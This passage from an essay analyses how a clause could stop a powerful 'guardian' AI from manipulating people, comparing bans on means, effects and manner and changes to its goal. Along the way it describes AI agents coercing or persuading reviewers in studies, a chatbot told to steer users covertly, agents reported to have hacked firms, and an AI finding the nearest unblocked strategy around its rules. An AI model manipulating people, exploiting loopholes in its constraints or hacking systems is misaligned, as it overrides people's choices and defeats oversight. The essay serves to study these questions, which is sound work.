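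It is also unclear what counts as a threat. When told to coerce, the two Claude models almost never threatened anyone in these three settings. But in about a quarter of their conversations, they used a tool that put the reviewer at a disadvantage, nearly always by recording the review as an obstacle to the software's release. The researchers call this a routine step and "at most ambiguously coercive". An honest project manager might do the same, but it still disadvantages the reviewer without any threatening language.

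An advantage of a means-based clause is that nobody has to establish whether a threat changed the outcome. If the clause bans threats, a guardian breaches it by making one. Of the 943 approvals that followed a threat, nearly all came either at the target's first reply or after the agent had also argued its case, and the approving agents never gave the threat as their reason. It is therefore hard to tell whether the threats had any effect.

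Smith and colleagues' definition of persuasion is the most awkward of their definitions for this view, which would leave persuasion free. It includes framings as well as arguments, and the second most common technique they recorded under it, after appeals to authority, was labelled "Manipulation". Removing false claims does not make persuasion harmless. When the agent tried to persuade and broke none of its instructions, approvals of requests that deserved rejection still rose by about 18 points. The researchers think persuasion may be the hardest of the three methods to guard against because it has so many legitimate uses. Their targets were AI agents, so the figures don't show how people would respond.

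### What the list omits

Lawyers have a maxim for interpreting lists, *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, which means that to mention one thing is to exclude others. If a lease forbids dogs, cats and rabbits, a court will often infer that the tenant may keep a goldfish, because the landlord could have written "animals" and didn't. This is only a presumption, which context can defeat. Nozick's theory has a similar structure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people in his state of nature are free to do anything that doesn't violate anyone else's rights.

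If a clause permits whatever it doesn't name, a guardian barred from force, threats and deception may still preselect "postpone" on a booking form, offer free computing time, and make 400 small adjustments to wording and timing. People have long exploited similar omissions in drug and tax law. Nozick combines constraints with a goal by ruling out the forbidden acts and then choosing whichever remaining act best serves the goal. That is sensible advice for a person with ordinary scruples and limited skill, but it also describes the search that leads to the nearest unblocked strategy, the permitted option closest to the banned one.

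The presumption that whatever is not banned is allowed makes sense in ordinary law because it mostly protects the weaker party. Citizens need to know in advance what the state can punish, and should not suffer because a legislature forgot something. But a guardian AI is far stronger than the people its list of bans is meant to protect, and they suffer the consequences of every omission. Many legal systems start from the opposite presumption for public authorities, which may do only what the law empowers them to do.

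Drafters usually repair a list by adding a general phrase, such as "or similar means". Courts tend to read such phrases narrowly, as covering only things of the same kind as the listed items. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the US Supreme Court considered a statute on stolen vehicles that listed cars, trucks and motorcycles, then added any other self-propelled vehicle not designed to run on rails. McBoyle had transported a stolen aeroplane, which fits that description. The Court still ruled in his favour, because the list suggested things that move on land and people deserve fair warning of what a criminal law forbids.

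Adding "or similar means" to the end of the guardian's clause would remove some of the certainty that made the clause attractive. An inspector who finds the ticked box would have to decide whether it resembles deception, and a director could no longer tell from the text what the guardian may do to her. The guardian would also have to guess, and if it is too cautious, it may withhold a useful warning. Courts can refine a vague phrase case by case because human offenders act slowly enough for judgments to keep up, but a guardian that guesses boldly may make thousands of changes before anyone rules on the first.

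"Similar" also has to mean similar in some particular way. If it means that the guardian applies pressure or says something misleading, the phrase adds little to "threats or deception". If it means that the guardian bypasses people's reasoning, the phrase probably covers the ticked box, but somebody then has to judge how each influence works on the person. If it means that the guardian changes as many decisions as a threat would, the phrase forbids the letter with true evidence, which the list was written to allow.

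## The view that a clause should ban the effect on people's choices

A clause can forbid a result instead of listing forbidden means, for example: "The guardian shall not change what any person decides, except to stop a listed catastrophe." Under this wording, the letter to the laboratory, the ticked box and the free computing time all break the clause if they change a director's decision, as does any method the drafters didn't foresee.

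Supporters of this wording argue that the guardian would gain nothing by switching to the nearest unblocked strategy, because the clause forbids the result whatever the method. A campaign that reduces the number of experiments from 60 to 12 is forbidden, just as threats that reduce it to 5 are. The wording is also closer to what people presumably wanted from the clause. A director who learns that the guardian engineered her decision would probably object just as much to a search ranking as to a threat.

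The clause is harder to enforce than a list of banned means, though, because an inspector has to know what the director would otherwise have decided, and choosing that comparison point is also hard.

### Noninterference between users of a computer

Computer scientists have an exact and very strict version of a ban on effects. In *Security Policies and Security Models*, Goguen and Meseguer (1982) called one group of users noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see. According to SRI, the research institute where they developed the idea, it has served as a formal basis for military security policies, which have to keep secrets from users of the same system who have a lower clearance.

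In their model, a machine is always in some state. Each command from a user may move it to a new state, and the state determines what each user sees. Take a guardian G, a director D and any sequence w of commands from any users. Write V(w) for what D sees after w, and w′ for the same sequence with all of G's commands deleted. Then G does not interfere with D if

V(w) = V(w′) for every possible sequence w.

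One failing sequence is enough to break the rule. The table tests three ways of setting up a computer that G and D share.

| Set-up | Commands | What D sees | What D sees with G's commands deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notice file for both | G writes "valve cracked", D opens the file | "Valve cracked" | A blank file |
| Separate files, on a shared disk with room for ten pages | G saves ten pages, D tries to save one | "Disk full" | "Page saved" |
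| Separate files, with five pages reserved for each user | G tries to save ten pages, D saves one | "Page saved" | "Page saved" |

In the second set-up, G never touches D's file, so a rule against reading or changing other people's files would miss the problem. The formal definition catches it even if nobody thought of full disks in advance. The third set-up satisfies the definition for every sequence, because what D sees depends only on what D has done. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* also warns that security properties are too subtle to capture just by banning certain behaviours.

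Noninterference is both too strict and too loose as a rule for a guardian. It forbids the true and useful warning in the first set-up, even if D ignores it, because it protects what she sees and not just what she decides. Yet it allows some indirect influence, because the test deletes only G's commands and leaves everyone else's in place. Suppose G briefs an insurer, who then writes to D about her premium. Deleting the briefing leaves the insurer's letter in the sequence, so D sees the same thing and G passes. G does interfere with the insurer, who saw the briefing, so drafters could close this gap by requiring noninterference with everybody, but a guardian that met that requirement could not communicate with anyone.

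Goguen and Meseguer also leave out what users learn outside the system. That is reasonable for a computer, but a guardian can act almost anywhere, so a model of it would have to include the whole world.

### Boundaries around people and groups

A proposal from AI safety research protects people less strictly because it allows influence through the senses. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings. Examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard and a national border. Critch wants to protect these boundaries rather than start from a list of people's interests. Observers with different values can often agree on where a boundary is, even if they disagree about what is good for the person inside it.

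*«Boundaries», Part 3a* makes this mathematical by dividing the world into four parts. For a person, V is the interior, P is what she perceives, A is how she acts, and E is everything else. The post measures "infiltration", or influence that gets in without passing through perception, by a quantity of this form, combined over all times t:

I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ).

Infiltration is the information that the state of the outside world gives about a person's next inner state and action, beyond what her present inner state, action and perceptions already give. If it is zero, the outside world affects her only through what she perceives. A device that stimulated her brain through her skull would raise infiltration, but a letter, however persuasive, would not, because it reaches her through her eyes.

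A clause that required zero infiltration would therefore have stopped the humanoids' lobotomies but not a superhumanly good argument. It might also allow serious harm done at a distance. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* gives the example of someone who destroys all your food sources without ever touching you.

The proposal must also allow for consent. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA, and sees no violation if each does so according to its own decision rule. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, the AI researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, gives the example of a patient who agrees to have a surgeon cut out a tumour. Without some protocol for consent, an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation.

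Dalrymple applies the idea to a guardian in a passage quoted in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*. A night-watchman AI gets a score based on how badly anyone has violated the worst-off citizen's boundaries and how far that citizen falls short of basic access to natural resources. The best possible score is zero. Because this is a goal rather than a side constraint of Nozick's kind, the guardian could violate a bystander's boundaries to prevent a worse violation of someone else's.

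Respecting boundaries also limits the protection a system can give. Dalrymple, as quoted in *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, expects that such a system could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

### Options, beliefs, preferences or decisions

Noninterference protects what people see, and boundaries protect the route by which influence reaches them. The illustrative clause protects what people decide, but drafters could instead have protected people's options, beliefs or preferences. The choice matters because each act in the table below breaks only one version of the clause.

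| What the guardian does | Options | Beliefs about the experiment | Preferences | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a true accident report, which the director believes, though she runs the experiment anyway | Same | Changed | Same | Same |
| Buys up the materials for a method she had already rejected, without her finding out | Changed | Same | Same | Same |
| Recommends novels that gradually reduce her taste for risk, at a time when she has no experiment to decide on | Same | Same | Changed | Same |
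| Ticks "postpone" on the booking form, which she submits without noticing | Same | Same | Same | Changed |

A clause about decisions would forbid only the ticked box. Its most worrying omission is the novels, because a director with less taste for risk may turn down every risky experiment for the rest of her career. If the clause covers those later refusals, somebody has to trace them back to the novels years afterwards.

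In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) found this gap in a draft of European law. The draft protected people's behaviour, but the paper points out that an AI system could distort someone's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour much later. It recommends protecting preferences explicitly. That would cover the novels, but it would also cover much of ordinary life, because teachers and friends change what people want all the time.

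### The European Union's ban on manipulation

The final text of the AI Act still refers to behaviour and decisions. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system if all of the following hold:

- Technique: the system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Objective or effect: the aim or the actual effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group. Either is enough.
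- Impaired decision: the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and so causes them to take one they would not otherwise have taken.
- Significant harm: this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to those people or to others.

The article therefore combines a ban on means with a ban on an effect. Breaking it requires both one of the techniques and a changed decision.

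The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the Act's prohibited practices, published in February 2025, explain how it reads the article. The ban applies only if all the conditions are met, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. It does not cover lawful persuasion. A system that learns manipulative techniques during training can be banned even if nobody intended it to learn them, which matters for a guardian that might discover such techniques by itself.

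Some of the article's terms remain hard to apply. Franklin and colleagues proposed that a person's decision is informed only if they understand it, have accurate information, are free from manipulation and understand how the AI is influencing them. By that standard, a director who reads the guardian's letter might never make an informed decision, because she may not understand why a far more capable mind chose those words.

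*EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported in July that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office, and that its new regulations counted "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks of AI. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported the first real test of the rules, which concerned hacking rather than manipulation. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) explained that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other firms, and that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached.

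The list of prohibited practices has also grown. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, with manipulation first. Eight of the prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

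To apply the new ban, a regulator has to examine what the system produces and, for adults, whether the person consented. Unlike in a manipulation case, the regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone would have decided differently.

### Warnings and other welcome influence

The main objection to an effect-based clause is that it forbids too much. Suppose the guardian discovers that a valve in 20 of the 60 laboratories planning to run the experiment is likely to crack. The fault could kill a technician but could not cause any listed catastrophe. Publishing a warning would break the clause, because most of the 20 directors would postpone, so the guardian can comply only by staying silent and leaving the technicians at risk. Even Mill expected the bystander at the unsafe bridge to give a warning.

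Someone who cares deeply about independence could accept this and tell the laboratories to inspect their own valves. But almost any large-scale action by a guardian also changes some decisions by accident. If it destroys an invading army's weapons, for example, people near the border will decide not to flee. Drafters could limit the ban to changes the guardian intends, but inspectors would then have to establish its intentions, and the guardian could still choose plans with convenient side effects.

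Most supporters would probably add a threshold, an exception or a harm condition.

A threshold allows small effects. Suppose the clause forbids any single act that changes the probability of someone's decision by more than five percentage points. The valve warning might lower a director's chance of going ahead from 60 per cent to 5, so it is still forbidden. The guardian's 400 adjustments, at a tenth of a point each, are all allowed, but this doesn't settle whether they add up to a forbidden influence. Raising the threshold to 55 points would allow the warning, along with nearly every other influence the guardian could have on the director.

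An exception for public warnings would let the guardian announce the cracked valve. But a guardian that knows of a thousand real hazards could publish only the 30 that affect experiments it wants to stop. Although every warning would be true, the guardian would still steer people's choices by selecting which ones to publish. An exception for advice that people request has a similar weakness, because the guardian could arrange for people to ask.

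The illustrative clause already has an exception for listed catastrophes, and this one is especially broad because almost any biology experiment has some tiny chance of contributing to a pandemic, and the guardian estimates that chance. The clause never mentions methods, so once the exception applies, it places no limits on them. The guardian could then lie to the director or threaten her, so drafters who rely on this exception would also need a list of forbidden methods.

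A harm condition, like the one in Article 5(1)(a), forbids only influence that leaves somebody significantly worse off. This allows the valve warning, but it also allows any steering that benefits people or does them no serious harm. A guardian that secretly ticks "postpone" on a dangerous experiment can argue that it protected everyone, and it may be right. Tegmark's protector god could say the same about most of its hidden nudges. A condition designed to stop swindlers would therefore rarely restrict a benevolent guardian, even though the clause is meant to prevent benevolent interference too.

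Harm can also be hard to attribute. The Act covers harm that accumulates over time, but Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, doubts that it will prevent the damage a chatbot can do over months of seemingly insignificant conversations. Krook's examples include a user with an eating disorder who received weight-loss advice.

The valve warning and the ticked box may both lead the same director to postpone the same experiment, and may prevent the same accident, so the size and harm of their effects do not always distinguish them. The warning influences her by giving her a reason she can check, while the ticked box works only if she overlooks it.

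## The view that a clause should judge how influence is exercised

A manner-based clause might read, "The guardian may influence people only in ways it has disclosed and that they would accept on reflection." Such a clause distinguishes the valve warning from the ticked box by how each influences people.

The guardian can publish the valve warning and say that it hopes the laboratories will postpone, without weakening the warning. Nearly every director would want to have heard the warning. If the guardian disclosed that it ticked "postpone" because it expected directors not to notice, the tick would stop working on anyone who read the disclosure. Few directors would approve of the tick on reflection.

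Unlike a list, this wording covers methods not yet invented. It also sets no limit on the size of the effect, so the guardian may change all 60 decisions if it does so openly and with good reasons. Inspectors can check the disclosure condition by comparing the guardian's published account with its conduct, without estimating what each director would otherwise have done. The reflection condition is harder to check because someone has to predict what people would accept.

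### Hidden influence and faulty states of mind

Each condition has a theory of manipulation behind it. In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), means influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. A director can weigh the guardian's wish for her to postpone, and resist it, only if she knows about it.

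The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not fit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice.

The theories disagree about a guardian that secretly moves a true and representative accident report to the top of a director's search results on the morning she decides. She reads it, gives it the weight it deserves, and postpones the experiment. This is manipulation on the hidden-influence theory, but not on Noggle's, because nothing in her mind has gone wrong. Suppose instead that the guardian announces that it intends to frighten her out of the experiment, then shows her a film of a burned technician every morning for a month. This is manipulation on Noggle's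 theory, because she ends up far more afraid than the risk warrants, but not on the hidden-influence theory, because she knows exactly what the guardian is doing. The illustrative clause forbids both, provided that she would reject the films on reflection.

Both theories have trouble accounting for nagging, which most people would call manipulative even though it is obvious and need not give anyone a false belief or a misplaced emotion. Some philosophers therefore count pressure that falls short of coercion as manipulation too. If the guardian sent a director the same accurate request 40 times a day, only the condition about reflection would rule it out.

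Noggle's theory also needs a standard for what is faulty, and philosophers disagree about whose standard to use. His 1996 version uses the influencer's own. By that standard, a guardian that sincerely overestimated a risk could terrify people without manipulating them. An objective standard would avoid this, but someone would have to know the true risk to apply it, and perhaps only the guardian does.

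In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) classify influence by awareness and assent. When people know about an influence, they call it persuasion if those people meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they do not assent. The illustrative clause would allow only persuasion. But "coercion" seems too strong a word in the case of the director with 40 messages a day, because she can still run her experiment.

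These definitions leave open how manipulation harms the person. Susser and colleagues hold that it undermines autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that someone can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, and that only empirical tests can show whether manipulative technology reduces autonomy. If so, drafters who want to protect autonomy cannot assume that a ban on manipulation will protect it.

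### What disclosure does

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed limiting government nudges by the publicity principle, which they took from the philosopher John Rawls. It bars a government from adopting a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its citizens. A city that puts fruit at eye level in its canteens can openly explain why. Subliminal messages fail the principle even in a good cause, because citizens cannot see them and so cannot monitor them.

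The principle applies to policies, so the city doesn't need to put a sign on the fruit shelf. A guardian could likewise announce once that it sets booking forms to favour caution. A director who read that announcement two years ago may still overlook the tick on a form. The illustrative clause has the same weakness unless its drafters specify when and where the guardian must disclose its influence.

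Defenders of nudges reply that some influence of this kind is unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and the choice affects what patients decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a passenger on a packed underground train. He cannot avoid bumping into people, but that does not entitle him to bump someone competing with him for a job out of the door just before it closes.

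In an October 2026 experiment, Smith, Eslami and colleagues measured how much disclosure reduces influence (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 2026). They asked 488 people in the United States to seek advice from a chatbot on a subject they felt unsure about. The researchers had told the chatbot to steer everyone towards a harmful conclusion, such as taking big risks with money, and to hide that it had an agenda. For 238 participants, an added interface interrupted after the third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. It labelled each manipulative reply, and participants could click to see the phrase in question, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

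Participants without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's conclusion on a 100-point scale, while those with it moved 3.3. Disclosure therefore reduced the shift by nearly four-fifths, although fewer than one in twenty messages from people who saw the disclosure challenged the chatbot's motives.

This is good evidence that some influence depends on concealment, but a guardian's disclosures would differ from the ones tested. The interface, a third party, labelled the chatbot as manipulative and named a harmful aim. A guardian would describe its own methods, and a friendly note that it had set the form to prevent accidents might increase trust. The researchers also tested only harmful aims, so it is unknown whether disclosure would weaken useful influence, such as the valve warning, just as much.

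The interface also relied on the chatbot to report its tactics honestly, because the labels came from a record the chatbot made, before each reply, of the tactic it was about to use. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the conversation alone, two human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all. Inspectors who could read a guardian's messages but not its plans would have the same difficulty.

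Too much disclosure can also fail. An early version of the interface had a panel that listed every tactic used so far, but the 12 people who tried that version rarely used the panel because they found the amount of information overwhelming. A guardian required to disclose everything could similarly comply by producing a log that nobody reads.

### Wordings at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies already have rules about how their models may influence people. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells it not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass a person's rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's standard for emotions. The constitution also includes a rule of thumb much like the publicity principle, that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing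 someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. It treats people's reliance on Claude as acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection.

The rule of thumb depends on whether the influencer would be comfortable disclosing its influence. That may work well for a model with ordinary scruples about secrecy. But a guardian convinced that its hidden adjustments save lives might be comfortable explaining them, and so pass the test without ever telling anyone about them.

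OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, in October 2026. Human agency is now one of five values, alongside faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, and care. Agency and harm minimization can conflict, as when a director has heard about the valve and still wants to go ahead, so a guardian would also need a rule for which prevails. Versions from 2025 had a more specific rule against the assistant steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and counted selective emphasis as steering. That rule would cover a guardian that published only the true warnings that served its agenda, unless that agenda could be said to belong to the people who wrote its mandate.

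Both companies wrote for assistants that mostly deal with people who have come to them for help and can close the conversation if they dislike how it is going. The laboratories, however, never asked for a guardian and cannot leave it.

### What a strong majority would oppose

Goertzel's AI Nanny has an inhibition against producing results that a strong majority would oppose "if they knew about the action in advance". The inhibition depends on whether people would accept an action but doesn't require the Nanny to disclose it, so the Nanny may act in secret as long as it calculates that most people would not have minded.

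The rule has some merit. It would have stopped the humanoids' lobotomies and, unlike a requirement of unanimous consent, it doesn't give every would-be terrorist a veto. But the Nanny has to predict the opposition itself, because Goertzel's list doesn't provide for a poll or jury. If it acts in secret, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Thoughtful people may suggest to the Nanny that it is misreading its goals, but they cannot dispute its prediction without seeing it.

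A test based on what a strong majority would oppose gives minorities little protection. If a strong majority means two-thirds, the Nanny may do things that 60 per cent of humanity would oppose. Every director and technician in the 100 laboratories could object to the Nanny's plans for the laboratories without changing the result, because most people have never heard of the experiment and have no view on it. Drafters could count only the people affected, but an experiment that might start an epidemic affects everybody.

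The rule also lets the Nanny change public opinion before it acts. If 70 per cent of people would oppose closing the laboratories, the Nanny needs to win over only one opponent in twenty to reduce opposition to 66.5 per cent, just under two-thirds. The inhibition also applies to a campaign to persuade people, but two-thirds of humanity would probably not oppose a series of accurate articles about laboratory accidents.

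Goertzel accepts that a single party might install the Nanny without asking everyone else's permission. In that case, the test of public opinion would apply only after the most important decision had been made.

### Extrapolated volition

Goertzel's test adds one fact to what people know, the action the Nanny is considering. Yudkowsky (2004) went much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition. He proposes that an AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act where these wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant this as the starting point for an AI's whole purpose, but a clause about what people "would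 accept on reflection" also needs some theory of this kind.

Yudkowsky distinguishes volitions by their distance from the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree with the volition if someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance, she would find her own extrapolated wish incomprehensible. For dealings between humans, Yudkowsky recommends staying at a short distance. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, because people are bad at predicting what someone else would come to want and too fond of meddling. He thinks AIs need different precautions. A guardian's clause would still do well to adopt the human rule, because others can check a short-distance claim by explaining the matter to the director and asking her. At a long distance, the guardian could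 justify almost anything by appealing to the wishes of a future director whom the present one would not recognize as herself.

Agreement between volitions depends on how strong and clear they are as well as on how many people share them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier to block a course of action than to start one. Minorities would therefore fare better than under Goertzel's rule, but they would have no guarantee. Yudkowsky concedes that if 80 per cent of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He declines to rule this out with a bill of rights because he expects he would get at least three rights in ten wrong. Instead, he considers appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the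 predicted outcome before the AI starts and could only approve or veto it.

Yudkowsky's proposal also separates acceptance from disclosure. He suspects that an AI would do harm by arguing with humanity, or even by displaying its reasoning, because people should invent their own philosophies rather than ask their extrapolated selves for answers. The illustrative clause, by contrast, would require the guardian to show how it had influenced people even if it had correctly predicted that they would approve.

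### Endorsement that the influence itself produces

Suppose that the guardian recommends novels to a director for a year. It publishes a note saying that the novels tend to make readers more cautious, but she doesn't see it. By the end of the year she has lost her taste for risk, and when somebody shows her the note, she says she is grateful. It is unclear whether she has accepted the influence on reflection, because she is judging it with the caution that the novels gave her.

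The problem is easier to see in symbols. Write p for the director's state of mind before an influence i, and i(p) for her state afterwards. Let A(x, i) mean that a person in state x would, on reflection, accept i. A test carried out afterwards requires

A(i(p), i).

A test based on people's approval passes any influence that causes them to approve of it. It passes both CelestAI's treatment of Lars, who ends up content, and a good mathematics course that a student hated at first, so it doesn't distinguish between them. It also rewards the guardian for producing approval. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar incentive in chatbots trained on human ratings, which may learn to win approval by any available means. They suggest, for example, that a confident tone may lead raters to approve wrong answers.

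The obvious repair is to ask the person before the influence occurs, which means requiring A(p, i). Carroll and colleagues propose something similar for social media, where a company could ask users how much time they want to spend on its platform next month and adjust its recommendations to match. A director told in advance that a reading list would reduce her taste for risk might well refuse it, and the gratitude she would have felt a year later would no longer count.

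Asking people beforehand has a drawback, because they sometimes reject changes that they would rightly value later. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the country in 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. This objection is serious for an AI that shapes the whole future, but weaker for a non-interference clause, which restricts only the guardian. People would remain free to change one another's minds, as abolitionists did.

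A harder problem is deciding what point in time "beforehand" refers to. After ten years of the guardian's recommendations, the director's answers are partly shaped by them. She might find each new influence acceptable by the views she held the day before, even if the whole series leads to an outcome she would have rejected at the start. Drafters could instead use the opinions people held before the guardian existed, but those would be ten years out of date, and anyone born since then would have none.

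Yudkowsky met the same difficulty in his own proposal, since the AI's actions would help to shape the future people whose values it consults. In 2004, he was still looking for a way to keep this from becoming an infinite regress. His partial answer is to begin with improvements that don't presuppose the quality in question. Asking how people would define wisdom if they were wiser is circular, but one can ask how they would define it if they knew more and thought faster, then repeat the exercise with the new definition. With a guardian, much depends on who decides what "knew more" includes. As Carroll and colleagues point out, someone who wants to keep a traveller off a plane can mention recent crashes that really happened.

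People's answers about which kinds of influence they accept can depend on how the question is worded, just as a patient's decision can depend on whether a surgeon quotes survival or death rates. It would be safer for someone other than the guardian to ask, before the guardian starts work. Most directors would probably accept accurate warnings and refuse any attempt to change their tastes. But people would have to renew the agreement as circumstances changed, and by the first renewal the guardian would have had years to influence them by the methods they had already accepted.

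## The view that no wording holds while the guardian gains from influence

A clause on means, effects or manner doesn't change the guardian's goal, so the guardian still has a reason to look for gaps the drafters missed. People who hold the fourth view expect a far more capable mind to find one eventually, however good the drafting. They would change the goal instead, for example by adding, "Nothing the guardian achieves by changing people's minds counts towards its goal."

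Under this wording, the guardian gains no more from a persuasion campaign that reduces the number of experiments from 60 to 12 than from leaving the laboratories alone, so it would have no reason to run the campaign, although it still could.

### Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky

In a comment on Arbital's article about the nearest unblocked strategy, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted most of the argument but drew a different conclusion from Yudkowsky's. He took it to show that nobody should build an AI that pursues an explicit, directly defined goal. To him, a system that maximizes one thing, with an ad hoc penalty for bad ways of getting it, looked "totally doomed" for many reasons, including this one. He argued that if designers cannot define what they want, they have to build something that does not maximize a definition. He therefore tended to say that the problem would not arise,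 while Yudkowsky called it serious.

Yudkowsky had trouble finding a claim on which he and Christiano clearly disagreed. His best guess was that they differed on whether advanced AIs will search a rich set of options for the one that scores highest. Yudkowsky thought they would, and he expected Christiano to disagree because of approval agents, which are AIs that take the actions an overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky bet that these would also turn out to maximize something once somebody worked out the design in more detail.

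If Christiano is right, the argument counts against patched maximizers but does not necessarily apply to other designs. Goertzel's AI Nanny, a maximizer with inhibitions added, is close to what Christiano thought reasonable people would avoid. But a guardian exists to prevent catastrophes, and it is not obvious how to build one that doesn't search for ways to achieve that result.

### How much a safe goal would have to specify

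In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue against patching a mathematical form. They accept that designers can patch any failure they have identified, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

In their model, r* stands for what the designers really want and r̂ for the goal they manage to give the AI. Both rank outcomes only, without regard to how the AI brought them about. If a highly capable AI that maximizes r̂ is to stay above a safety threshold V, then r̂ must carry a minimum amount of information about r*, in bits:

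I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ v).

Here p is the best chance a capable AI has, averaged over the worlds it might be in, of bringing about any one outcome. The value v is slightly more than the designers could expect from an AI that maximized an arbitrary goal. D measures how different two biased coins are, one that lands heads with probability V and the other with probability v.

Suppose, with invented figures, that V is 0.5, v is 0.001 and p is one in a billion. Then D is about 4 bits, and the goal needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a company could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. They count an entire future history as one outcome, and describing one might take terabytes. The goal would also have to cover perhaps billions of safe outcomes, because most would turn out to be unattainable.

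The proof also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about how good any other is. This is a strong assumption, since most people told that an AI must not give them heroin would guess that the same rule applies to cocaine. A second theorem allows perfect generalization within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous. The theorems therefore give a precise form to Yudkowsky's claim that human values are too complicated to convey in a few patches, but they also partly assume that claim.

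They suggest either limiting the AI's capabilities or continuing to update its goal. Neither remedy suits a guardian well. A guardian has to be more capable than any government, and if people keep updating its goal, it has a reason to influence them.

### When an AI has a reason to control something

Designers who want to remove the guardian's reason for influencing people need a test for whether it has one. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) provides such a test using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, arrows run from causes to effects, a square marks the agent's decision, and a diamond marks its utility, which is what the agent is trying to increase.

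In their example, a lecturer who wants students to do well in a test decides whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects attendance, and attendance affects test results. Illness affects attendance too, but the lecturer cannot make students ill or well. Reviews of the lecturer's latest paper are unrelated to the decision or the test.

An agent can have an incentive to control a variable X only if a path of arrows runs from its decision to X and on to its utility. Attendance is on such a path, while illness and the reviews are not. Whether the incentive exists also depends on the numbers. Roughly, it exists if the agent's expected utility would change when X alone took the value it would have had under some other decision.

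In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues apply the test to a system that recommends posts to get clicks. The posts can affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. Designers can remove this incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks it would have got if the user's opinions had stayed the same.

A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) illustrates the difference this makes. The system lines up five posts, and after each one the user either clicks on the next or leaves. The user has a 50 per cent chance of clicking on a post about cats and a 40 per cent chance of clicking on one about pandas. But anyone who reads one panda post becomes so keen on pandas that they click on every panda post after it.

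Five panda posts therefore bring an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, and five cat posts bring 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125, or about 0.97, so an ordinary system shows pandas. The redesigned system calculates as if the first panda post had no effect on the user's tastes. It gets only about 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it shows cats.

### Delicate state and the person on the path

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), Farquhar, Carey and Everitt turn this redesign into a general method. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to define a goal for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example, because it may be wrong for anyone to specify which beliefs an AI should promote. A share price may be another, because deliberately moving it can be illegal.

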